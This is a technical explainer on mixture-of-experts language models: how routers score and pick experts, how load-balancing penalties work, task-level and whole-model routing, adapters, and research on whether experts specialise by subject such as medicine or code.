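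In the first three layers of DeepSeek-V4, one of DeepSeek's newest models, the choice of experts isn't learned. A fixed formula selects them from each token's ID number. In those layers, "bank" goes to the same experts whether the text is about rivers or savings, and the other words sent to those experts may have nothing to do with water or money. This suggests that the designers weren't trying to give each expert a meaningful field.

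DeepSeek trains separate models when it wants specialists in recognisable fields. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training one copy of a general base model for mathematics, another for coding, and others for following instructions and for working as agents. Each copy is a complete network that developers can test and run on its own. DeepSeek then trains a single model to imitate them all. This model writes its own text, and training adjusts its predictions towards those of the specialists. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, trained specialists in 28 domains for its M4 model and then merged them.

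These specialists resemble AI services much more than a layer's experts do, and training them separately prevents the interference that worried Jacobs and colleagues. But the downloadable model contains the specialists' abilities in one shared set of weights. DeepSeek's report calls the separate models "domain-specific experts", which is closer to the 1991 meaning of "expert" than to its meaning for the 384 experts in each layer of the finished model.

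## What happens to a token inside a sparse model, and what do all tokens share?

Qwen3-30B-A3B is an open-weight language model that Alibaba released in 2025. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes its model family, which handles 119 languages and dialects. The model is small by current standards and therefore convenient for outside researchers, several of whom have measured which experts it uses. It has 48 layers with 128 experts each, and each layer runs eight experts per token. A token therefore passes through 384 of the model's 6,144 experts before the model predicts the next token.

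### One token in one layer

The token enters a layer as a hidden state of 2,048 numbers. Attention adds information from earlier tokens. Normalisation then rescales the hidden state to a standard magnitude, and the result, h, goes to the router.

The router is a table of weights, P, with a row of 2,048 numbers for each expert. To score an expert, the router multiplies each number in that expert's row by the number in the same position in h and adds up the products. The full list of scores is written Ph. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* describes this single step as the standard router in open models. Each router in Qwen3-30B-A3B has only about 262,000 weights, while each expert has 4.7 million.

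The eight experts with the highest scores run, and a softmax turns their scores into shares. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, describe the usual steps inside an expert. Two tables of weights turn h into two shorter lists, each with 768 numbers in Qwen's model. The expert applies a fixed curve to each number in the first list, multiplies the two lists position by position, and uses a third table to turn the product back into 2,048 numbers. The layer then weights the eight outputs by their shares and adds their sum to the hidden state from before normalisation.

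Attention and experts only add to the hidden state, so by the end of the model it is the sum of the token's starting list, 48 additions from attention and 48 from the expert layers. A final normalisation and the output layer turn that sum into a score for every possible next token.

### A case with four experts

A toy layer with four experts, two of which run, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, (2, 1), and the layer skips normalisation.

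| Expert | Row in the router | Score | Share | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.6) | 1.6 | 60% | (3, −1) |
| B | (0.9, −0.6) | 1.2 | 40% | (−2, 4) |
| C | (−0.2, 0.7) | 0.3 | none | does not run |
| D | (−0.5, 0.1) | −0.9 | none | does not run |

Expert A's score is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.6. A and B have the highest scores, so they run. The first number of the layer's output is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−2) = 1, and the second is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 4 = 1. Adding (1, 1) to the old hidden state gives (3, 2). The next layer receives only those two numbers, with no record of which expert contributed what.

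If an engineer disabled B, the router would use C instead. C's score is much lower than B's, so A's share would rise from 60 to 79 per cent. If C's output were (0, 2), the new hidden state would be about (4.4, 0.6). The router in the next layer would receive this different hidden state and might choose different experts, even though the engineer had not changed that layer.

In the real model, no single expert's share dominates the sum. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured the shares in the thirtieth layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. On average, the top expert gets 23 per cent, the second 17 and the third 14, and the eighth still gets 7.

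Because the router only multiplies and adds, tokens with similar hidden states get similar scores and tend to go to the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick confirmed this in five models in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026). They also gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in everyday text and in text about programming. Both occurrences went to largely the same experts in the first layer. The overlap shrank in later layers because attention had mixed in more of the surrounding text.

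### Keeping every expert busy

Shazeer's team found that a router trained without any balancing ends up sending most tokens to the same few experts. An expert that scores slightly higher at the start processes more tokens, so training updates it more often. It then improves faster than the others, and the router learns to choose it even more. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demons in the Detail* that this imbalance also slows the computation. Developers spread the experts over many chips, and the other chips have to wait for the one with the busiest experts.

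The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the prediction error during training:

L = n Σ fᵢ pᵢ

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of the router's choices that go to expert i, and pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives that expert before choosing. With four experts used evenly, fᵢ and pᵢ are both 0.25 for each expert and the penalty is 1. If both are 0.7 for one expert and 0.1 for each of the others, the penalty is 2.08. If one expert gets everything, the penalty is 4. Training can't smoothly adjust a count such as fᵢ, so it adjusts the probabilities instead, pushing each pᵢ down in proportion to fᵢ. In the example with the 0.7 expert, that expert's probability is pushed down seven times as strongly as any other's.

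This pressure works against experts for small subjects. With perfectly even use, every expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B runs for 6.25 per cent of tokens. If medical text made up 1 per cent of the training data, an expert that ran only for medical tokens, and for all of them, would have less than a sixth of that load, so the penalty would push other tokens towards it. Developers give the penalty a small weight, so a medical expert could still survive if it improved prediction enough. It would also be closer to an even load in Kimi K3, where each expert's even share is 1.8 per cent of tokens.

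Some developers avoid the penalty because it can pull the router away from the choices that predict text best. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) instead adds an adjustable number, called a bias, to each expert's score. Training lowers the bias of overused experts and raises that of underused ones. In the toy layer, a bias of −1.4 would reduce A's score to 0.2, and C would run in its place. In tests on models with one and three billion weights, this method gave better predictions and more even use of experts than the penalty.

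A more radical alternative, expert choice, reverses the selection. Each expert picks a fixed number of tokens from those the model is processing together, so all experts are equally busy. Whether a token is processed by a particular expert then depends on which other tokens are present.

### Why small batches scatter a subject

Training software processes texts in batches and divides each batch among chips, so one chip may hold only a handful of texts, often on the same subject. Qiu and colleagues, several of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, found that most open training software calculated the penalty separately for each chip's share and then averaged the results.

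Four experts might divide the work by subject, with A and B sharing the tokens of a program equally and C and D doing the same for a legal contract. The penalty calculated over both texts together is 1, its lowest value, because all four experts are used evenly. Calculated for each text separately, it is 4 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2, because two experts are idle each time. Training with the per-text penalty would therefore break up this division and send parts of the program to all four experts.

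Qiu and colleagues trained otherwise identical models, calculating the penalty over small or large batches of texts. In a model with 15 billion weights, increasing the batch from 16 texts to 512 raised the score on school maths problems from 48 to 54 per cent, but general knowledge improved by less than one point. With small batches, no expert ran for more than 15 per cent of the tokens in code or mathematics, while with large batches many experts ran for over 20 per cent of the tokens in mathematics.

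A large batch helps because its texts are more varied. Its larger number of tokens, which gives a more accurate count of how busy each expert is, hardly matters. To test this, the researchers calculated the penalty from a random sample of the large batch that had only as many tokens as the small one. The model trained this way predicted text almost exactly as well as the one that used the whole large batch. Replacing the penalty with biases updated from small batches did not solve the problem either, since the model then predicted text worse than with the ordinary penalty.

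Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a possible explanation. They split each hidden state into a part shared by all tokens in the batch and a part that differs between tokens. The shared part pushes every token towards the same experts, so the penalty trains the router to ignore it. In a varied batch, this loses little information about subjects. But if the batch contains only code, the features that identify the text as code belong to the shared part, so the router learns to ignore them. The shared part also changes from one small batch to the next, which makes it harder for the router to learn to use informative features.

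According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), early models such as OpenMoE balanced the load across experts over small batches, while Qwen3 balances it over large batches and DeepSeek-V3 uses biases. *Function Over Form* (2026) includes balancing within each text only as an extreme case for comparison. Wang and colleagues also needed large batches to train EMO, which limits each document to a pool of experts. Balancing over large batches allows experts to specialise by subject but doesn't reward them for doing so.

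### What every token shares

Before a token reaches any expert, the model looks up its starting list of numbers in an embedding table, which is the same for all texts. All tokens also go through the same attention layers, normalisation steps, routers and output layer. Many models also have shared experts, which run for every token and whose outputs the layer adds to the weighted sum. One of the models that Qiu and colleagues trained had four shared experts, plus four that the router chose for each token from a larger pool. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a more typical ratio, with one shared expert and six chosen from 256. The first two of that model's 50 layers have no choice of experts.

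Qwen3-30B-A3B has no shared experts, so the weights that all tokens share are easy to count. Each expert consists of three tables of 2,048 by 768 weights. Together, the 6,144 experts hold 29 billion weights, or 95 per cent of the 30.5 billion total that Qwen reports. All tokens share the remaining 1.5 billion, or 5 per cent. About 0.6 billion of these are in the embedding table and the output layer, and nearly all the rest are in attention.

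Each token uses 3.3 billion weights, of which 1.8 billion belong to the chosen experts and 1.5 billion to the common part. The common part is only a twentieth of the model but almost half of the weights behind each prediction. In the larger gpt-oss-120b, its share of the model is even smaller, since OpenAI's figures put 98 per cent of the weights in the expert blocks.

The hospital's discharge letter and prescription therefore go through the same attention layers, even if the router sends them to entirely different experts. Attention can also spread an expert's effects, so if an expert changes the hidden state of "warfarin", later layers can carry that change to every token that follows.

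### A hundred tokens

A short paragraph has about 100 tokens. If the router picked experts evenly and at random, it would skip a given expert on any one token with a probability of 120/128, or 0.9375, and on all 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9375¹⁰⁰, or about 0.16 per cent. On average, only about ten of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B would go unused.

Real routing is less scattered than even, random routing would be. In *The Limits of Speculation*, Amankulov and Mamatin (2026) counted the experts that neighbouring tokens used in a coding version of the model. In *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted the experts used in the general version, taking one token at a time from each of up to 16 separate requests. The table compares their counts with the number that even, random routing would give.

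| Tokens | Experts per layer if random | Experts per layer measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 neighbouring | 15.5 | 12.1 |
| 8 neighbouring | 51.6 | 26.1 |
| 10 neighbouring | 60.9 | 29.0 |
| Up to 16, from separate requests | 82 | 48.8 |

The last row exaggerates the difference, because the random figure assumes 16 tokens in every group and some groups were smaller. The rows for neighbouring tokens don't have this problem, and ten consecutive tokens still used fewer than half as many experts as random routing would.

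Some experts are more popular than others, which explains part of the difference. *Cacheable by Design?* (Suram, 2026) recorded the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B chose for 8,000 tokens each of prose, code, mathematics and medical text. About half of the experts, or 67 per layer, received 95 per cent of the choices. A 100-token paragraph involves 800 choices in each layer. If it followed the same pattern, only 40 choices would go to the other 61 experts, so the paragraph could use at most 107 of the 128.

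The real number is probably well below that, because neighbouring tokens often reuse the same experts. Suram found that an expert had a 44 per cent chance of running again for the next token, twice the chance expected from how often it runs overall. *A Spatio-Temporal Expert Prefetching Framework for Efficient MoE-based LLM Inference* (2026) also found nearly twice the expected overlap in several models, though its baseline assumed perfectly even routing.

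Counts for longer passages come from a different kind of model, which drafts a whole passage and then refines it. *Temporal Expert Caching for Accelerating Inference in MoE Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that such a model used about 78 of the 256 experts in a layer for 64 tokens, and about 150 for 384 tokens. The random calculation is therefore too high, but a paragraph still uses many times the eight experts per layer that one token needs. Some newer models use a smaller share of their experts for each token. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that one version of Qwen3.5 uses ten of 512. At that ratio, even random routing would leave 14 per cent of the experts unused over 100 tokens.

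A batch of mixed requests quickly uses most of the experts in a layer. *XShare* (2026) found that 32 tokens from a batch of requests used 62 per cent of the experts, and 64 tokens used 95 per cent.

If experts were like services, a programmer who wanted only help with code could load the experts for code and leave the others on the disk. Suram was trying to run a larger Qwen model on a home computer whose fast memory could hold only a fraction of it. He used his records from the smaller model to simulate keeping only some experts in fast memory, for one layer and for code alone. Keeping the most recently used 13 per cent supplied 66 per cent of the experts that the text needed. To supply 95 per cent, the computer would have had to keep about half of the layer's experts.

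The choice of experts is also flexible. Oncescu and colleagues let each token keep its three highest-scoring experts and filled the other five places with experts the computer had already loaded for other requests. Qwen3-30B-A3B then solved 80.0 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 80.4 per cent under normal routing. With only the top three experts, it solved 51.2 per cent. The additional experts contributed, but it made little difference which ones they were. Separate AI services are not interchangeable in this way, since a hospital could not replace its drug checker with whichever supplier was available.

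When the model writes a 500-token discharge letter, it runs experts 192,000 times, and the average expert handles 31 of the letter's tokens. In a chain of reasoning as long as the 32,768 tokens that Oncescu and colleagues allowed for each answer, the average expert would run about 2,000 times. Each time, the layer immediately merges the expert's output with those of seven others. Each expert performs a step in a computation, and only the whole model receives a request such as translating a letter.

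## Does routing whole tasks instead of tokens bring experts closer to services?

A router can keep the same experts for many tokens instead of choosing new ones for each. When the hospital wants a discharge letter in Spanish, the router could choose experts once per sentence, or once for the whole job because the job is translation into Spanish. A router outside the network could also send the letter to one of several complete models. The longer each choice lasts, the fewer weights a job uses and the easier it is to run those weights separately. But an expert or model that handles fewer kinds of text also learns from fewer kinds, and someone or something has to recognise what the job is.

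### One choice per language

In *Beyond Distillation*, Kudugunta, Huang and colleagues at Google (2021) compared several of these options in machine translation, where every job has an obvious label. They trained models to translate between English and 15 other languages. Each model had an encoder to read the original sentence and a decoder to write the translation. Every second layer had 32 experts, two of which ran for each input.

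The token-level router used each token's hidden state, as routers in current language models do. The sentence-level router used the average over the sentence's tokens. The task-level router received only a label, either the target language or the language pair. When the label is the target language, French-to-English and German-to-English count as one task.

The table gives the average quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

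| Encoder chooses by | Decoder chooses by | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| No experts (dense model) | No experts | 20.0 |
| Fixed assignment | Fixed assignment | 17.6 |
| Sentence | Sentence | 19.9 |
| Token | Token | 22.6 |
| Language pair | Language pair | 21.4 |
| Target language | Target language | 22.9 |
| Language pair | Token | 22.4 |
| Target language | Token | 22.3 |
| Token | Language pair | 23.0 |
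| Token | Target language | 23.6 |

The best combination routed by token in the encoder and by target language in the decoder. Kudugunta and colleagues wrote that all types of task-level routing beat token-level routing, but three of their six combinations scored below the token-level score of 22.6. The model with a fixed assignment of experts to tasks did worst. It translated into English as well as the token-routed model did, but it scored 10.2 when translating from English, compared with 20.4 for the token-routed model. Letting the router learn how to divide the experts therefore worked better than fixing the division by task in advance.

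Task-level routing makes it easy to extract a small network from the full model. The task label determines the experts before any text arrives, so a server that translates only into French needs just two of the 32 experts in each of the decoder's expert layers. It produces the same translations as the full model, because the missing experts would not have run anyway. The task-routed model's peak speed was also almost twice that of the token-routed model, which spent 27 per cent of its time moving data between chips.

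Distillation, the usual way to get a small model from a large one, trains the small model to imitate the large one. Across eight translation directions, an ordinary dense model scored 25.9 on average and the token-routed model 28.2. A dense model distilled from the token-routed model scored 26.9, keeping less than half of the token-routed model's advantage. The task-routed model scored 29.0, and its score did not drop when it was reduced to the experts for one language.

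This comes much closer than Qwen3-30B-A3B to passing the test of whether a part can be used without the rest. The experiments did not test whether a part can be removed. With 16 target languages, each language could have its own two experts in every layer, but nothing required the router to assign them that way. All translation into English also uses the same decoder experts, so an operator could not remove French-to-English and keep German-to-English.

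Kudugunta and colleagues then trained models with 128 experts per layer and 13 billion weights on 102 languages. Keeping only the experts for one target language reduced the decoder from 6.5 billion weights to 200 million. But the encoder still routed by token and needed all its experts, so the extracted translator kept about half of the full model's weights. Peak speed rose by a factor of 2.6. Task-level routing was slightly better for translation out of English and token-level routing for translation into English, perhaps because training on one language helps the others more when they can share any of the decoder's experts.

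In the token-routed model, the decoder's experts were already partly divided by language. Each language used a few experts slightly more than the rest, and related languages, such as Spanish and Catalan or Russian and Ukrainian, used similar experts most. Routing by label made this division strict.

### Experts for kinds of task

Most text tasks are harder to tell apart than languages. In *Eliciting and Understanding Cross-Task Skills with Task-Level Mixture-of-Experts*, Ye, Zha and Ren (2022) used 120 such tasks, including recognising emotions, detecting spam and answering trivia questions. They started from BART-Base, a small language model with 12 layers, and made three copies of every layer. Each copy was an expert with its own attention, and the router chose one copy per layer for each task.

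The average score on these tasks rose from 48.9 with a single shared network to 50.5 with learned routing. Giving each task two randomly chosen copies per layer produced 50.4, but with twice the computation. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from separating tasks, regardless of how they were grouped. Learned routing had a clearer advantage on 18 new tasks with a few training examples each. Compared with training BART-Base directly on each new task, learned routing improved results by 12.3 per cent on average, random routing by 10.2 and the shared network by 9.7.

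The router also learned to group tasks in some of the ways people do, without being given those categories. Early in training it began to send classification tasks and text-writing tasks to different experts, and later it made finer distinctions. But classification tasks also tend to have short answers, so Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the router was sorting by the kind of task, the length of the answer or something else.

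To test how much these experts mattered, the researchers disabled the three most closely associated with classification, so the router had to use its second choices. The emotion-recognition score fell from 82 to 16, but the film-review score fell only from 92 to 89 and the spam score hardly changed. Two question-answering tasks were almost unaffected, as the hospital would want when removing experts. But disabling three random experts also lowered the emotion score, to 64. The human category helped predict which experts a task would use, but not how much its score would fall without them.

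### Requests without labels

Large language models nevertheless kept token-level routing. One likely reason is that the requests they receive are hard to sort by task. Someone might paste in their father's discharge letter and ask what it means in Spanish and whether he can still take ibuprofen. The request has no task label, and the answer involves both translation and drug checking, perhaps in the same sentence. A label such as "translation" would also be too broad, since it covers poems as well as prescriptions. Most training text has no task labels either.

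A router could try to recognise the task from the text. Sentence-level routing is a simple version of this, and in the Google experiment it did slightly worse than a model with no experts. Token-level routing needs no list of tasks, and each token's hidden state already reflects the surrounding text. Task-level routing also speeds up a popular chatbot less than a French translator, because the chatbot's mixed requests keep nearly all the experts in use. Some newer models, such as EMO, choose a pool of experts for each document, also without labels.

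### Small add-ons for a shared model

Developers can also leave the general model as it is and add a small part for each task. The most common kind is a low-rank adapter. Where the model uses a table of weights W, the adapted model uses

W + BA,

where A and B are two much narrower tables. Training changes only A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. With A and B only eight numbers wide, the adapter adds 65,536, or 0.4 per cent. A company can therefore keep hundreds of adapters for one base model and load whichever it needs.

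*Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs* (Ostapenko, Su and colleagues, 2024) describes a library of adapters built by grouping tasks whose adapters had similar weights. A router could select adapters for new inputs without further training. This combination handled unfamiliar tasks better than other methods of building and using a library.

Public collections of adapters are larger and messier. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that matches a request to a known task, using a few examples of each task, and then selects adapters that suit it. When the collection included an adapter for the right task, the method did as well as an "oracle" that was told in advance which adapter to use. It also worked with more than 1,500 adapters of uneven quality.

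Adapters are easy to replace. The hospital could retrain its billing adapter without changing the base model or the translation adapter. Deleting an adapter restores the base model exactly, so it removes only what the adapter added. A base model already trained on Spanish will still translate the letter, perhaps less well. An adapter also can't run without the base model.

Testing gets harder when a router combines adapters. *LoRAWeaver* (2026) describes a method that estimates how each adapter would respond to a request, compares the estimate with a stored profile of that adapter, and combines the best matches. It does this separately at every place where adapters attach, of which there are 64 in one version of Meta's Llama 2. A request might therefore run through an untested combination, even if each adapter in it has been tested individually.

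Developers can also use small additions to restrict a model. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its safeguards for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic listed several methods that work within the same model to limit help with building frontier language models, including parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes low-rank adapters. It said users would not see these safeguards. For topics such as biology and cybersecurity, it used visible safeguards that could pass the request to a different model.

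### Choosing among whole models

OpenAI made routing between models a central part of ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The router's choice depended on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, a 2026 survey, points out that presenting GPT-5 this way made it unclear what counts as a model.

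Each model in such a system has its own weights, which restores most of what the hospital got from separate suppliers. OpenAI could test the GPT-5 models separately, and it applied its stricter safeguards for biological and chemical risks to the reasoning model in particular. Customers can also withhold a model from some users. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, GPT-6 Astra is off by default for these customers, who can turn it on for specific roles.

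A developer can also easily upgrade one model without disturbing the rest, as Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, told Goldman (2025) in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. OpenAI has since updated ChatGPT's everyday levels to GPT-6.2 while keeping its Pro level on GPT-6 Pro. A breakdown can also affect only one model. When GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, began returning errors in July 2026, GitHub rerouted requests and advised programmers to select another model (GitHub, 2026).

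These models are still not services for different jobs, because OpenAI divided GPT-5 by difficulty. Both main models could translate letters and answer questions about drugs. Without the reasoning model, the system would be worse at hard problems but would still cover the same subjects. Each model also has to learn languages and medicine itself or copy that knowledge from another model, whereas experts in one network share much of it.

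OpenAI planned from the start to merge the GPT-5 models into one, and ChatGPT has largely moved in that direction. In December 2025, the company stopped automatically sending free users' difficult questions to a reasoning model, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. In August 2026, it announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that a single model would give paying users both instant answers and deeper reasoning. A slider now sets how long the model reasons.

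OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a similar arrangement in late 2026. When users select GPT-6, a single model, GPT-6 Sol, handles every level from Instant to Extra High, and GPT-6 Astra handles Pro. ChatGPT still switches models automatically in some cases, such as when a user reaches a limit, but users now make most of the choices the GPT-5 router once made.

### When the router is wrong

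A router over whole models can cause failures in every job, even if each model behaves exactly as it did in testing. Suppose the hospital's reasoning model misses one wrong dose in a thousand and its fast model misses one in twenty. If the router mistakes a tenth of the difficult letters for easy ones and sends them to the fast model, the system will miss about six wrong doses in a thousand, six times the rate measured by testing the reasoning model alone.

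Such faults were visible to users in the first days of GPT-5, when they complained of inconsistent answers. OpenAI said it had fixed buggy routing and brought back an older model for paying customers. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Goldman that the router might be sending parts of one question to different models whose answers contradicted each other, though he could not confirm this.

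OpenAI also kept training the GPT-5 router on signals such as when users switched models and which answers they preferred. This training can change which questions reach each model even when the models stay the same, so the hospital would have to retest the whole system. The router must also read every request to direct it, including the billing records that the translator never sees.

Users may not know that a router has sent their request to a different model. A post in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's plan to notify programmers whose requests it was already rerouting after security checks. Without such a notice, a hospital could not tell which model's test results applied to a given letter. The hospital could avoid much of this problem by choosing the model for each job itself, because its software already labels the job as a discharge letter,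 a prescription or a bill, while a chatbot's router has to infer that label.

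## Do experts correspond to subjects such as medicine or code?

The router in a language model receives no label showing whether a token comes from a hospital discharge letter or a computer program. Training could still produce separate experts for medicine and code if that division helped the model predict text. Researchers test this by running texts on different subjects through a model and counting which experts the router chooses. Of four such counts from 2024, two found hardly any division by subject and two found a marked one.

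### Grammar and vocabulary

*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024), written by the model's own developers, reports one of the first counts of how text from different sources is divided among experts. They used the Pile, a large public collection of text sorted by source, and measured what share of the tokens from each source went to each of the eight experts in the first layer, a middle layer and the last. The shares were very similar for scientific papers, biology abstracts and works of philosophy. They differed slightly only for a set of artificial maths problems.

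The form of the text affected the choice of expert more than its subject did. Indentation tokens in code went to the same experts, especially in the first and last layers, and the tokens that make up a word such as "Question" often went to the same expert. In the middle layer, two neighbouring tokens had the same first-choice expert about a quarter of the time, twice as often as expected by chance.

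*OpenMoE* (2024) reports a similar count for a model with 32 experts per layer. Code, books and web pages used largely the same experts, and so did different programming languages. Human languages differed more. The model tended to send both Japanese and Korean text to one expert, and both simplified and traditional Chinese to two others.

The experts' specialisation by language seemed to come from the tokens themselves, since different languages mostly use different ones. OpenMoE's router sent each token to the same few experts almost regardless of context. The token "ed" went to the same experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led". One expert received "can", "will" and "would", and another received "have", "has" and "had". Expert 21 mainly received equals signs, line breaks and the word "and", which made it look like a specialist in code and mathematics because these tokens are common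 in both.

OpenMoE's router settled which experts handle each token very early in training, and kept those choices even after the developers cut code from 52 to 20 per cent of the training text. The developers suggested that once an expert has learned to handle a token, sending that token elsewhere raises the prediction error, so training restores the original routing. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that OpenMoE's routing did not depend on context because the model had too little training. In their test with gpt-oss-20b, the choice of experts for "apple" did depend on context in later layers.

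### Models with clearer divisions

*OLMoE* (2024) reports much stronger specialisation in a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which runs eight of the 64 experts in each layer. For an expert E and a domain D, its measure is

specialisation = N(E, D) / N(D),

where N(D) is the number of tokens from the domain and N(E, D) is the number of those for which E is among the chosen experts. Even use would give 12.5 per cent. One expert in the first layer scored nearly 100 per cent for papers from arXiv, a repository of scientific articles. Ordinary web pages used the experts much more evenly.

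Even the arXiv expert may have processed mostly text from other domains, because the measure doesn't adjust for how common each domain is.

Vocabulary also explains some of OLMoE's divisions. In one middle layer, the router often sent tokens from scientific papers and code to the same experts. One of these experts tended to receive tokens such as "GHz", "sq" and "median", which occur in both kinds of text. Other experts in that layer tended to receive words for family members, places in Asia and the Middle East, or religion, including "God", "Quran" and "Lord". These groups are closer to subjects than OpenMoE's auxiliary verbs are, but a text about religion also contains many other words.

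The fourth count, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), compares two models with 16 billion weights whose training balanced the load across experts differently. One used a penalty applied to each text separately, and the other used adjustable biases that balanced the load over a whole batch. DeepSeek divided each expert's load by its even share, so a value of 2 means that the expert ran twice as often as it would under even use. In the model balanced over whole batches, these values varied more across three domains of the Pile.

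In smaller models with one billion weights, the freedom to specialise that comes from balancing over batches helped prediction slightly. It reduced the prediction error from 2.258 to 2.253, which corresponds to giving the correct token about half a per cent more probability on average.

### Why the counts disagreed

The OLMoE researchers also applied their measure to Mixtral and found that it used its experts almost evenly in every domain, so the disagreement came mostly from differences between the models. They suspect that Mistral made Mixtral by upcycling, which would mean copying each feed-forward block of its dense model, Mistral 7B, into eight experts and continuing training from there. Experts that begin as copies may never become very different. This account of Mixtral's origin is a plausible guess, for which *OpenMoE* cites a post on the social network X.

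Mixtral's design would have discouraged its experts from specialising in narrow subjects anyway, because each expert has to handle about a quarter of all tokens, far more than medicine or law would supply. OpenMoE's weak specialisation may be partly due to load balancing over small batches, which spreads the tokens of a single subject across experts.

Later counts have not shown that experts correspond to subjects. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) repeated the Pile count with a newer model and found that each expert received text from the different sources in roughly the same proportions as in the whole collection.

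### A standing committee

If most subjects use the same experts, a few of those experts may process much of the input. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a group in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine domains such as mathematics, biology and medicine, and business and law. For each domain, they averaged the share the router gave each expert and listed the top experts in every layer (eight for Qwen).

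The overlap between two domains was scored as the number of experts on both domains' lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of eight with seven experts in common score 7/9, or 0.78, and identical lists score 1. The average was about 0.87 in all three models. In one layer of Qwen it fell to 0.53, so some layers did separate the domains.

Wang, Xu and colleagues then picked out the experts that ranked high in more than 80 per cent of the domains and whose rank varied least. This "standing committee" had one to five members per layer. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5 per cent of the total share. In one layer of Qwen, five of 128 received 67 per cent. Words such as "what", "suppose" and "the" repeatedly went to the same committee members in at least three of the nine domains, while technical terms went to many different experts.

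Much of the committee's dominance may come from recording the router's shares, by default, only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice questions tend to end in the same way whatever their subject, and after each one the model is about to name an answer. When Suram counted every token in Qwen's texts, the choices were much less concentrated, and it took about half of a layer's experts to account for 95 per cent of them.

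They repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web pages in ten languages and again found small committees, with 12 to 66 per cent of the total share, but made up mostly of different experts. Of the 14 layers for which they list the new committees, six have no expert in common with the exam's committee, and the other eight have only one. The committees therefore seem to be shared across the subjects within one kind of text more than across all text.

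Blocking the committee in a single layer sharply reduced DeepSeek-V2-Lite's exam score. The model normally answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly, but only 12 per cent with the committee blocked in an early layer, 9 per cent in a middle layer and 3 per cent in the last. In more than a third of cases it gave no answer. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with blocking other experts, so some of the damage might come from disturbing any well-used part of the layer. Still, a hospital that wanted to run only the experts for medicine would need to include the committee, and removing it would harm every other subject in the exam.

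### Domain experts and driver experts

*What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the experts a task uses from those that most affect its answers. The study tested Mixtral and two older models from DeepSeek and Alibaba on school maths problems, MMLU, and recognising emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends*.

To find "domain experts", they multiplied how often an expert ran for a task by how certain the router was about its share:

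S = (1 − H) · A

Here A is the fraction of inputs the expert runs on, and H is the average of −p log p, where p is the expert's share. An expert that runs on half of the inputs and has an H of 0.2 scores 0.4.

To find "driver experts", they slightly changed the router's scores before it assigned the shares and measured how far the model's predictions moved. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

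D = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x)),

where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the model gives to a token x before and after the change. D is zero if the predictions stay the same. Most experts turned out to be neither domain experts nor drivers, and the drivers had their greatest influence in the middle layers.

Hu and colleagues then weakened each group by multiplying the router's scores for it by a factor such as 0.8. The table gives the percentage of maths problems each model solved.

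| Model | Unchanged | Domain experts weakened | Driver experts weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 80.1 | 78.1 | 75.2 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 84.6 | 81.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen-MoE | 81.2 | 80.4 | 75.0 |

In mathematics, weakening the experts with the strongest preference for the task lowered scores less than weakening the drivers. On MMLU, weakening either group lowered scores by at most about two points. Strengthening either group generally improved scores, but in mathematics the reported gains are identical for the two groups in all three models. That is odd, given how different the effects of weakening them were, and it may be an error.

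Some drivers in mathematics responded to words such as "sum" and "minimum", and those in MMLU responded to "what" and "because". An expert that responds to "because" probably matters in both law and medicine. Hu and colleagues tested each group on the task they had selected it for, so their results do not show how much other abilities would suffer.

### Similar tokens, similar experts

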